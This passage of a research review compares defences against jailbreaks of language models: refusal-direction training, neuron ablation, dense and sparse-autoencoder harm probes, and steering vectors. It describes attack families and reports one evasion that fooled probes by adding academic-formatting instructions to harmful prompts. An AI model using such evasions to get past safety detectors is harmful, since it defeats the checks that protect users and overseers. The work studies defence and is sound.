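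| Model | Training | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of prompt attacks | Success when the refusal direction is suppressed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 4.9% | 16.5% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Continuous adversarial | 7.4% | 9.2% | 36.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 7.6% | 7.8% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 13.5% | 41.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
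| Mistral-7B | Continuous adversarial | 9.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 5.8% | 18.4% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal training | 5.1% | 26.5% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Continuous adversarial | 4.4% | 12.0% | 64.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 5.2% | 9.2% | 18.8% | 11.3% |

In Llama, the generalization gap was 12 points after refusal training and almost zero after ReFAT. The gap was also smaller with ReFAT in Mistral (13 points instead of 28) and Gemma (4 instead of 21). Over-refusal and MMLU scores were nearly the same under both kinds of training, so neither refusing more harmless requests nor losing general ability explains the improvement.

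Less concentrated refusal may not explain why ReFAT works either. Continuous adversarial training left Gemma more vulnerable to suppression of the refusal direction than refusal training did, yet prompt attacks succeeded less than half as often. In Mistral, it barely changed vulnerability to suppression but still reduced the success of prompt attacks by about a third. A model can therefore become more resistant to new prompt attacks while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction. ReFAT may work mainly because it trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is suppressed, which resembles the effect of a jailbreak.

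The training data contained none of the attacks, but Yu and colleagues had analysed the same four attack families before designing ReFAT. They also chose its settings partly by using requests from one of the test collections. Some optimised strings still worked by pushing the model into Italian or an informal English dialect, whereas the direction was calculated from instructions in standard English.

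### How much suppression is enough

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, varied the amount of suppression during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, suppresses the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens with a set probability. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, so attacks that supply the start of such an answer don't count as unseen. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results against two families of attack absent from training: optimised strings and requests disguised as programming tasks.

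| Suppression probability | Success of requests disguised as code | Success of optimised strings | Success when the refusal direction is suppressed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

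At a probability of 0.3, the coding disguise almost never worked, and over-refusal was only 3.5 points higher than without suppression. But suppressing the refusal direction still made the model comply with 73.5% of harmful requests. The model became much more resistant to this unseen attack before it became less dependent on the direction. Probabilities above 0.5 added little protection and greatly increased over-refusal.

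The benefit also varied between models. At a probability of 0.5, the coding disguise never worked on Gemma-7B but still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 77.5% after plain refusal training.

### Switching off the main refusal neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, targeted neurons instead of a direction. They identified neurons important for refusal, then switched them off in stages while training the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. By the end, when they switched the neurons back on, other parts of the model should also have learned to refuse.

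They tested four models on ten ways of rewriting 440 harmful requests, none of which they had used in training. They did not report results for the original requests, but the simplest rewrite, which turns a request into a question, is a rough substitute. The next table compares it with the average of the other nine, which include slang, role play and persuasion. A model fine-tuned for this benchmark judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

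| Model | Version | Success of plain questions | Success of other rewrites | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 19.8% | 44.0% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Retrained | 12.5% | 13.3% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 41.1% | 49.1% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Retrained | 18.9% | 17.7% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 36.8% | 54.9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Retrained | 27.3% | 33.7% | 4% |
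| Qwen-3-4B | Original | 44.1% | 71.5% | 3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | Retrained | 6.8% | 29.5% | 1% |

The difference between the two kinds of prompt shrank in every model, though only from 27 to 23 points in Qwen. Four persuasive rewrites still succeeded against Qwen about half the time. Over-refusal hardly changed, but that test was easy because the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts.

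It is unclear how much of this improvement came from switching off neurons. On Gemma-2-2B, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran two controls, one that switched off no neurons and one that switched off random neurons, but they tested these only against an attack that deletes neurons. On a scale from 0 for harmless answers to 1 for fully harmful ones, the original model scored 0.71, the controls 0.52 and 0.50, and the full method 0.23. Choosing the right neurons therefore helped protect the model against this kind of tampering. Because the tests with rewritten prompts lacked these controls, the improvement there could come largely from the 1,000 extra examples of safe and unsafe answers.

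Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also compared their method with two others on Llama-3-8B. Their method allowed 17.8% of the rewritten requests to succeed, compared with 21.8% for DeepRefusal and 16.1% for Circuit Breakers. DeepRefusal refused 48% of the harmless prompts, and Circuit Breakers refused 4%. An attack that deletes neurons scored 0.79 against Circuit Breakers, close to its 0.84 against the original model, but only 0.03 against their method. Circuit Breakers therefore resisted unseen prompts about as well as their method did, but was far more vulnerable to neuron deletion.

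## Detecting harmful requests in unseen jailbreaks with sparse probes

A jailbreak that suppresses refusal may still leave signs in a model's activations that the request is harmful, and a separate detector can use these signs to block it. The standard detector is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations. It is dense, meaning that it gives some weight to nearly all of the thousands of numbers in the activations. A sparse probe uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In most direct comparisons, dense probes generalized better than sparse probes, although several research teams had expected the opposite.

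### How an SAE probe works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature on each token, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

activations = Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i) + constant + error

Training keeps both the error and the number of active features small. It uses no labels, so it doesn't push the SAE to learn features for harm in particular. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as violence.

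To build a probe, a researcher runs the SAE on labelled prompts and selects k features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select those whose average strength differs most between the two classes. For a harm detector, that means the features with the largest values of

|average strength on harmful prompts − average strength on harmless prompts|

Researchers then fit a logistic regression to the selected features, usually 16 or 128, with an L1 penalty on its weights. If only one feature is selected, the probe is a threshold on that feature. They also have to decide how to combine features across a prompt's tokens. Some probes use only the last token's features, while others use max pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt.

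The encoder computes the features from the activations, so an SAE probe has no information that a dense probe lacks. It can only do better if the features make the right rule easier to find. The hope was that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts and that the SAE gives each concept its own feature. A probe limited to a few features would then keep the most important concepts, while a dense probe could also pick up many weak, spurious cues. But the selection step ranks features by how well they separate the training prompts. As in the three-cue example, a sparse probe therefore avoids a spurious cue only if an invariant one ranks higher.

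### The Google DeepMind test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful intent whether or not the model refused, so a prompt kept its "harmful" label even when a jailbreak worked.

The in-distribution data combined harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution data combined AdvBench with internal chat data and a benchmark of prompts that chatbots often wrongly refuse because they look toxic. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution test set had 3,850.

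The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They used four in training (three role-play prompts and an optimised string of characters) and held out two for the out-of-distribution test. One of the held-out jailbreaks is another role-play prompt, so it is only partly an unseen attack. Where they had a choice, the researchers trained on the weaker jailbreaks to make the test harder. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, and used different tasks for training and testing.

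The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, sparse probes became nearly perfect in distribution but were still clearly worse than the dense probe out of distribution. Selecting the features by L1 regression instead of by average difference gave similar results. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The team had predicted that the sparse probes would lose less performance under the shift than the dense probe, but they lost more.

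### Why the sparse probes fell behind

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise in particular training examples, spurious correlations that hold throughout the training distribution, and the true signal. Noise cannot explain the result, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the training distribution. The sparse probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal.

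The team suggests several reasons and suspects a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even if it is, the SAE may represent those concepts poorly or lack some of them. The SAE may also represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, so limiting the number of features would not favour the real ones.

One of their experiments separates the effect of the SAE from the effect of using few features. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, without the error term. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUROC was 0.002 lower in distribution and 0.048 lower out of distribution. With the fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution drop was 0.039. The dense probe had access to every feature, so a limit on the number of features cannot explain these drops. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly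 for unfamiliar prompts.

This may happen because an SAE is itself a trained network, so it is also subject to distribution shift. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested SAEs on text with increasing numbers of typos. As the text became less familiar, reconstruction error grew and more spurious features became active. Those features would then misrepresent the prompt to a probe, even if the probe's features had been selected well.

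Even with the same SAE, sparser probes did worse in the DeepMind test. Increasing the number of features from one to five or more closed most of the gap to the dense probe.

### A near-perfect baseline and clean data

Sparsity was a disadvantage in this experiment, but the dense probe's score of 0.999 left a sparse probe almost no room to do better. A harder test, on which dense probes also made many errors, would be more informative. The team also did not tune any attack against the probes.

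Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features that best separated an early version of the harmful and harmless data, and found one that seemed to detect question marks. The harmless data contained questions, while the harmful examples were all commands. The researchers removed this difference and others, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before the final comparison. They say this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe would presumably have learned the same cues if SAEs had not exposed them.

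A sparse probe would probably have learned the spurious cues too, since the question-mark feature was among the best at separating the classes. The SAE was useful because people could read its features and correct the data, which is a different benefit from having a sparse rule that ignores such cues by itself.

Dense probes can fail badly when nobody cleans the data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained dense probes on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. In-distribution accuracy was above 98%, but a probe on Llama-3.1-8B then detected only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. A probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the HarmBench requests, even though it flagged 10% of the prompts in another harmless collection. A better threshold would not fully solve this, because the flagged harmless prompts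 scored higher than every HarmBench request, so the AUROC for separating those two collections cannot be above 0.90.

To find out what such probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts. When they also changed the structure, the probe flagged only 4%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes in distribution, so the training task did not require understanding harm.

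Training data may explain most of the difference between this failure and DeepMind's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues had removed the difference between questions and commands, and their harmless training examples included harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, so alarming words did not reliably predict the label. These examples resemble the counterfactual pairs that Teney and colleagues recommend. Neither study varied only the training data, so this explanation is untested.

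### Translated and encoded prompts

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), an earlier, preliminary note from Anthropic, found an advantage for SAE features when test prompts were translated or encoded. The researchers trained probes only on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests related to biological weapons. On a set of test prompts that they encoded or translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, the probe on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the probe on raw activations. This gap was larger than on the same prompts in their original form.

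Translation and encoding can also evade refusal training, so this result is relevant evidence about unseen attacks. However, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The SAE also had an advantage because its training data contained extra biology text.

The successful SAE probe was not very sparse. An L1 penalty limited its weights, but the probe had no fixed limit on the number of features, and max pooling gave it about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token. Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt by applying a short series of tests to individual features. The trees did worse than logistic regression, though trees on SAE features did better than trees on raw activations. SAE features therefore seem to be better inputs than raw activations for a rule limited to a few numbers, but that limit still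 reduced accuracy.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the dense probe in Anthropic's comparison was too weak. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the SAE features and the raw activations, taking the highest value of each feature or activation dimension across the prompt. This makes sense for SAE features, which ideally each represent one concept, but a single dimension of the raw activations rarely has a meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

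Their results depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes on the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. With max pooling, they won on 19.6%, but adding the new dense probe to the comparison reduced this to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not check whether the SAE probes' advantage on it would also shrink. In a post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels say they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they had a strong baseline.

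Anthropic's note also shows an SAE probe relying on a spurious cue. One feature was active on instructions about academic formatting, which appeared mostly in harmless training prompts, so the probe learned to associate it with harmlessness. The researchers combined each of 300 harmful prompts with three versions of such instructions, and almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. The attack worked on both probes, although the researchers had found it by inspecting the SAE features. An attack built in the same way from the raw activations was far less effective against either probe.

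This is a small adaptive attack, and it exposes the weakness in the original argument for sparse probes. The L1 penalty kept the formatting feature because it was useful in training. Readable features made the weakness easy for a defender or an attacker to find, but did not prevent it.

### Harmful intent or refusal

Yeo and colleagues report the most striking result in favour of sparse probes. They trained a probe on the refusal features they had identified in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with a dense probe on each model's activations. Both probes learned from plain harmful and harmless prompts, and were tested on new plain harmful requests and on disguised requests that had jailbroken the model.

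On the successful jailbreaks, the sparse probe scored 0.85 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, while the dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03. The apparently large advantage of sparsity on unseen attacks depends on which answer counted as correct.

Yeo and colleagues write that a probe that captured refusal should classify these disguised harmful requests as harmless, and they criticise the dense probe for failing to distinguish them from plain harmful requests. The correct label for a successful jailbreak therefore appears to have been "harmless", because the model did not refuse it. A control probe on random features supports this reading. It scored 0 on plain harmful requests and 1.0 on successful jailbreaks in Gemma, and 0.99 and 0.01 in Llama. A probe that gives almost every prompt the same answer would score near 0 on one group and near 1 on the other only if the two groups had opposite labels.

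On this reading, the share of successful jailbreaks that each probe called harmful is one minus its score.

| Model | Probe | Plain harmful requests called harmful | Successful jailbreaks called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Dense | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sparse | 88% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse | 83% | 34% |

The dense probe would be better in both models at DeepMind's task, which is to detect harmful intent even when a jailbreak works. In Llama, the result that Yeo and colleagues count as near-total failure would be near-total success at this task. The sparse probe is better at predicting whether the model will refuse. As a safety filter, it would be least useful where one is needed, because it tends to miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

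The dense probe's success is not fully established either, because the scores cover only harmful requests. A probe that flagged every prompt would also catch every jailbreak. A fair test of whether the probe detects harmful intent would include harmless prompts disguised in the same ways.

The pattern fits what Yeo and colleagues found inside the two models. Successful jailbreaks weakened the harm features only slightly in Llama, where the dense probe flagged nearly all of these prompts, but much more in Gemma, where it flagged about half. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports that some activations still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when an attack succeeds. Its detector combines the activations that best separate the two classes.

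Sparsity alone does not explain why the sparse probe predicted refusal well. Yeo and colleagues chose its features because changing them changed whether the model refused, and a probe that used random features was useless. As in the Sparse IRM experiments, a small set of features worked well because they were chosen by a criterion other than training accuracy.

### Features that recognise only one form of a concept

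Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes much more widely, on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several standard methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. When training data were plentiful, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when data were scarce or classes were unequal in size. They also did not help when labels were wrong, although pruning had helped image networks in that situation.

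For eight tasks, the researchers tested the probes on changed prompts, such as translations or versions that replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The dense probe usually generalized better than the sparse one. None of these changes was a jailbreak, but one failure suggests how a jailbreak could defeat a sparse probe.

The task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The SAE feature selected as the best match for the concept, which an automated description linked to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, and it was weaker in every other language they tried than in English. It detected only one way of expressing the concept.

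A harm feature could have the same limitation. It might be active when a request names a weapon directly but not when the request uses a cipher or a euphemism. A probe that relied on it would then fail, even though the feature's human-readable description sounded right. A probe with many inputs is more likely to have some that stay active when the request's form changes. This may be why Anthropic's probe, which used many pooled features, handled translation well, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

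*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied another abstract concept, whether a model has the information to answer a question. Single-feature probes and dense probes for Gemma 2 were trained on questions about short passages, where the best features were about 80% accurate and the dense probes about 90%. On four other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. A few features matched the dense probe on another set of passages and beat it on questions about celebrities, but the features did poorly on yes/no questions.

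Using more features improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on the other kinds of question. Some of those kinds had useful features, but the search on the original data had not ranked them highly. A developer who wants to detect unseen attacks would have the same problem, because they would have no examples of the attack to use in finding the right feature. Pruning has a similar difficulty finding subnetworks that generalize.

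### Low-variance signals and SAEGuardBench

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) uses SAEGuardBench to compare eight methods of detecting jailbreaks on six datasets and four models. Probes on raw activations beat probes on SAE features in every model.

| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
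| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

The gap remained when Rahman changed the layer, used wider SAEs, trained nonlinear classifiers or tested transfer between datasets. In all but the largest model, the gap was much larger than the loss of about 0.05 that Smith and colleagues measured with a dense probe on reconstructed activations.

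Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which minimises the squared error of the reconstruction and so favours the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. An SAE that ignored the second direction would lose only 1% of the variance, even if that direction perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Rahman's analysis, one safety-related direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% in the part the SAE left out. Combining SAE features with the raw activations recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance.

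Similarly, in Anthropic's note, a probe trained only on the SAE's error term did about as well as one trained on the features or the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that the sparsity penalty weakens every feature and leaves a small part of each in the error. Under either explanation, a detector that uses only the features misses information about harm.

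A probe with no useful information should guess and score about 0.5, so lost information does not easily explain the score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both that score and the score of 0.712 could also reflect an SAE that suits the chat model poorly. Smith and colleagues improved their sparse probes by fine-tuning the SAE on chat data, and Bricken and colleagues found that performance fell when the SAE and the probe used different chat formats. SAEGuardBench may therefore overstate the disadvantage of a well-matched SAE.

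Rahman proposes using raw, dense activations to detect jailbreaks and sparse SAE features only to explain why the detector flagged a prompt. The detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets.

### Few concepts or poor features

Researchers disagree about what these negative results are evidence against. In an exchange about the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that sparse probes do not really test SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly divided a model's activations into concepts that people understand, he would not expect sparse probes on those concepts to generalize much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few reasonable concepts. He said this might have been true, but he considered the arguments for it fairly weak.

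Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied in the same exchange that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a useful SAE should help to detect it. He would have accepted sparse probes that came close to the dense one. A clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. He added that his team's loss of enthusiasm for SAEs rested on several other failures too, and that the few successes seemed narrow. (SAEs have done better at steering, where *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports an advantage over other methods.)

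The experiment on rebuilt activations partly supports Nanda, since the SAE lost useful information even when the probe could use everything that remained. But Marks's version of the hypothesis is the one that matters for whether sparsity makes detection generalize. The evidence on that question is more consistent than the dispute about SAEs suggests. Sparse probes improved as Smith and colleagues gave them more features, and Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets.

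The favourable results for SAEs also come from probes with many features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) studied harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, using activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Probes on max-pooled SAE features beat probes on raw activations, but they worked best with about 1,000 features. Asking the model about the passage and training a dense probe on the resulting activations worked better still, but required more computation. This method also generalized well between English and other languages and between conversations and other text.

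In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that SAE features beat a model's ordinary activations in safety classification. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the SAE probe in this study used the whole SAE dictionary, while the dense baselines used only a single token. These results suggest that SAE features can be good inputs to a detector, but they do not show that a detector should use only a few of them.

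Marks thinks a fairer test would let people approve or reject features based on their meaning. One of his earlier methods did this to remove gender from an occupation classifier, without needing labelled examples that isolate gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this with a language model as the judge. For three tasks where SAE probes had generalized badly, the model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the original losses because most of the remaining features were relevant but did not work under the shift.

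Bricken and colleagues removed the academic-formatting feature from their classifier by hand and retrained it. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on human-written prompts. Several of the synthetic sets contained the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a classifier that ignored it would score worse on them. They would have needed harmful prompts with academic formatting, like those in their attack, to measure any benefit from removing the feature.

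## Sparse interventions tested on attacks held out of training

Researchers can use SAE features to steer a model towards refusing a harmful request, instead of using them to detect it. The most direct evidence that sparsity helps against unseen attacks comes from tests of CC-Delta (context-conditioned delta steering). In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich compared it with dense steering on attacks that neither method had learned from.

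### How CC-Delta finds what a jailbreak changes

CC-Delta learns from pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request, and the other is the same request inside a jailbreak template. Because the words of the request are identical in both, any difference in the model's activations on those words comes from their context. The method runs an SAE on these words in each prompt, averages every feature's strength over them and subtracts:

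difference for feature f = average strength in the plain request − average strength inside the template

A statistical filter then chooses the features to change. It first discards any feature that differs in more than 95% of the pairs, since such a feature probably reflects the general style of the templates. It then applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a feature's differences lean consistently in one direction. Because an SAE with 65,000 features would produce thousands of false positives at the usual 5% threshold, the method corrects for the number of tests. It ranks the surviving features by

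|median difference| / standard deviation of the differences

and selects the top n. This favours features that change in a similar way in most pairs over those that change a great deal in a few.

To steer the model, CC-Delta adds α times the average difference to each selected feature at every ordinary token. It then converts the features back into activations and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the rest of the activations stay unchanged. The model usually refuses the plain request, so undoing what the template changed should make it refuse the disguised one too.

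### A sparse way to choose a dense vector

An SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so for fixed settings the whole procedure reduces to adding one vector to the activations:

v = α × Σ (average difference for feature f × direction of feature f), summed over the n selected features

Sparsity affects only how the method chooses v, which is itself dense because a feature's direction generally involves most of the thousands of numbers in the activations. Developers can calculate v once and then run the model without the SAE.

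The dense baseline, contrastive activation addition (CAA), also adds a fixed vector at the same layer. Its vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the plain requests and on the jailbreaks. If both methods averaged over the same tokens, CAA's vector would be the sum above with every SAE feature included, plus a term for the SAE's error. CC-Delta drops most of those features, much as the Lasso drops features of little use, but effective steering still often needed tens to hundreds.

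### Results on the held-out attacks

Assogba and colleagues used 404 harmful requests for training and another 404 for testing. Training covered five attacks that wrap the request in a template, four of them based on role play. The researchers held out seven attacks. One uses a sixth template, which presents the request as part of a data set to complete. The other six rewrite the request, five with persuasion and one by breaking up sensitive words, so the seven represent about three families.

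On these attacks, CC-Delta balanced safety and utility better than CAA in all four models tested. The difference was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where CAA severely damaged the model's general performance. The result for Gemma 2 9B fits the sparsity hypothesis best, because CAA did better on the attacks used in training while CC-Delta did better on the held-out ones.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack in which a second model rewrites each request up to 20 times in response to the target's answers. The table shows safety scores, where 100 means the answers contained nothing harmful. For each method, it gives the best score with no utility measure (MMLU, instruction following or fluency) falling by more than 10 points, and the best score with a limit of 25 points.

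| Model | No steering | CAA, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | CAA, 25-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA in all eight comparisons, but the attack still obtained most of the harmful content under the stricter limit. OpenAI's Moderation API, used as a prompt filter, scored between 36 and 39, higher than CC-Delta under that limit in every model. That comparison assumes the filter never blocks a harmless prompt.

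CAA's score for Llama is the same under both limits, apparently because the next strength tested caused a drop of more than 25 points. Testing more strengths might therefore have narrowed the gap. CAA has only its strength to adjust, while CC-Delta also has the number of features. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings based on results on the test prompts, which would favour CC-Delta because it has more combinations to try.

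### Comparison with methods that retrain the model

The comparison with fine-tuned defences covers all 12 fixed attacks together, including the five that CC-Delta learned from, so it does not measure performance on unseen attacks alone. The two fine-tuned defences are Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during fine-tuning and teaches it to answer safely anyway. Each cell gives safety, then utility, which is the average of the three measures. The steering methods may lose at most 10 points on any measure.

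| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | Circuit Breakers | Latent adversarial training | Safety reminder in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 77.3 / 84.2 |
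| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 64.1 / 85.1 |

In Qwen, latent adversarial training was safer than CC-Delta and reduced utility less. In Llama, Circuit Breakers matched CC-Delta's safety without reducing utility, and a simple reminder to behave responsibly did slightly better than either. CC-Delta has the advantage that a developer can increase its strength. Assogba and colleagues report that in Llama it can come close to the safety of latent adversarial training while preserving much more utility.

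The utility score is unfair to Circuit Breakers because it measures fluency on answers to harmful requests, which Circuit Breakers is designed to disrupt. In Qwen, Circuit Breakers reduced fluency from 99.8 to 1.9, but instruction following fell only from 80.2 to 77.0 and MMLU from 74.3 to 73.1. The two fine-tuned defences also used different data, and about twice as much, so none of these differences can be attributed to sparsity.

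### Whether sparse features or careful selection helped

The comparison with CAA comes closer to isolating sparsity, because both methods used the same prompt pairs and the same layer. But CC-Delta, unlike CAA, also uses only the words of the request and applies a statistical filter. Assogba and colleagues tested these additions separately on Llama. Steering with SAE features alone made the model safe but nearly useless. Adding only the restriction to the request's words still gave a much worse trade-off than the full method. Applying the same restriction to CAA removed CAA's safety benefit.

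SAE features alone were therefore not enough. The tests did not include a dense method with a comparable filter, such as one that keeps only the activation dimensions that shift consistently, so the gain could come from the filter alone or from combining it with SAE features.

The researchers compared 13 SAEs for Gemma 2 at the same layer and found no consistent relation between the number of active features and the quality of steering. If sparsity itself were responsible, one might expect sparser SAEs to work better.

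It is also unclear what the selected features represent. In Llama, automated descriptions link the top-ranked features to subjects such as free-speech law, musicians and health drinks. All of the top 25 were weaker inside the jailbreak templates, and 19 were never active there. This fits the idea that jailbreaks suppress features, but the ten highest-ranked features had almost the same average strength on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9. They might respond to something plain requests have in common, such as appearing at the start of a prompt, rather than to harm.

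### Steering with one refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini with a much sparser intervention, changing only one SAE feature. They identified candidate features from the model's refusal of a single harmful request, then chose one by its effect on 250 prompts from the benchmark they later used in their main tests. The improvement on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence about unseen attacks.

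An attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation is a better test, because it was not used to choose the feature. Its average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% at the weaker setting and 32.6% at the stronger one. A system prompt about safety reduced the rate to 29.4% and left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged.

The table shows the cost of steering on questions that have nothing to do with refusal.

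| Setting | MMLU | School mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| Weaker steering | 58.6% | 70.0% | 60.1% |
| Stronger steering | 36.0% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to these questions, so over-refusal does not explain the losses. They also found that amplifying a feature linked to philosophy could reduce accuracy even more. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents. Steering Llama-3.1-8B caused a similar loss. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% as its refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%.

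Changing only one feature did not keep the side effects small. Even a single feature has a dense direction, and a large push along it can disrupt everything later layers compute. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering did poorly because it used too few features. But CC-Delta also selects features differently, uses different layers and adds a measured shift instead of a fixed high value, so we cannot tell from the two studies which difference mattered. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their method with a dense steering vector, so the effect of sparsity is unknown.

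### Rescaling a fifth of the attention heads

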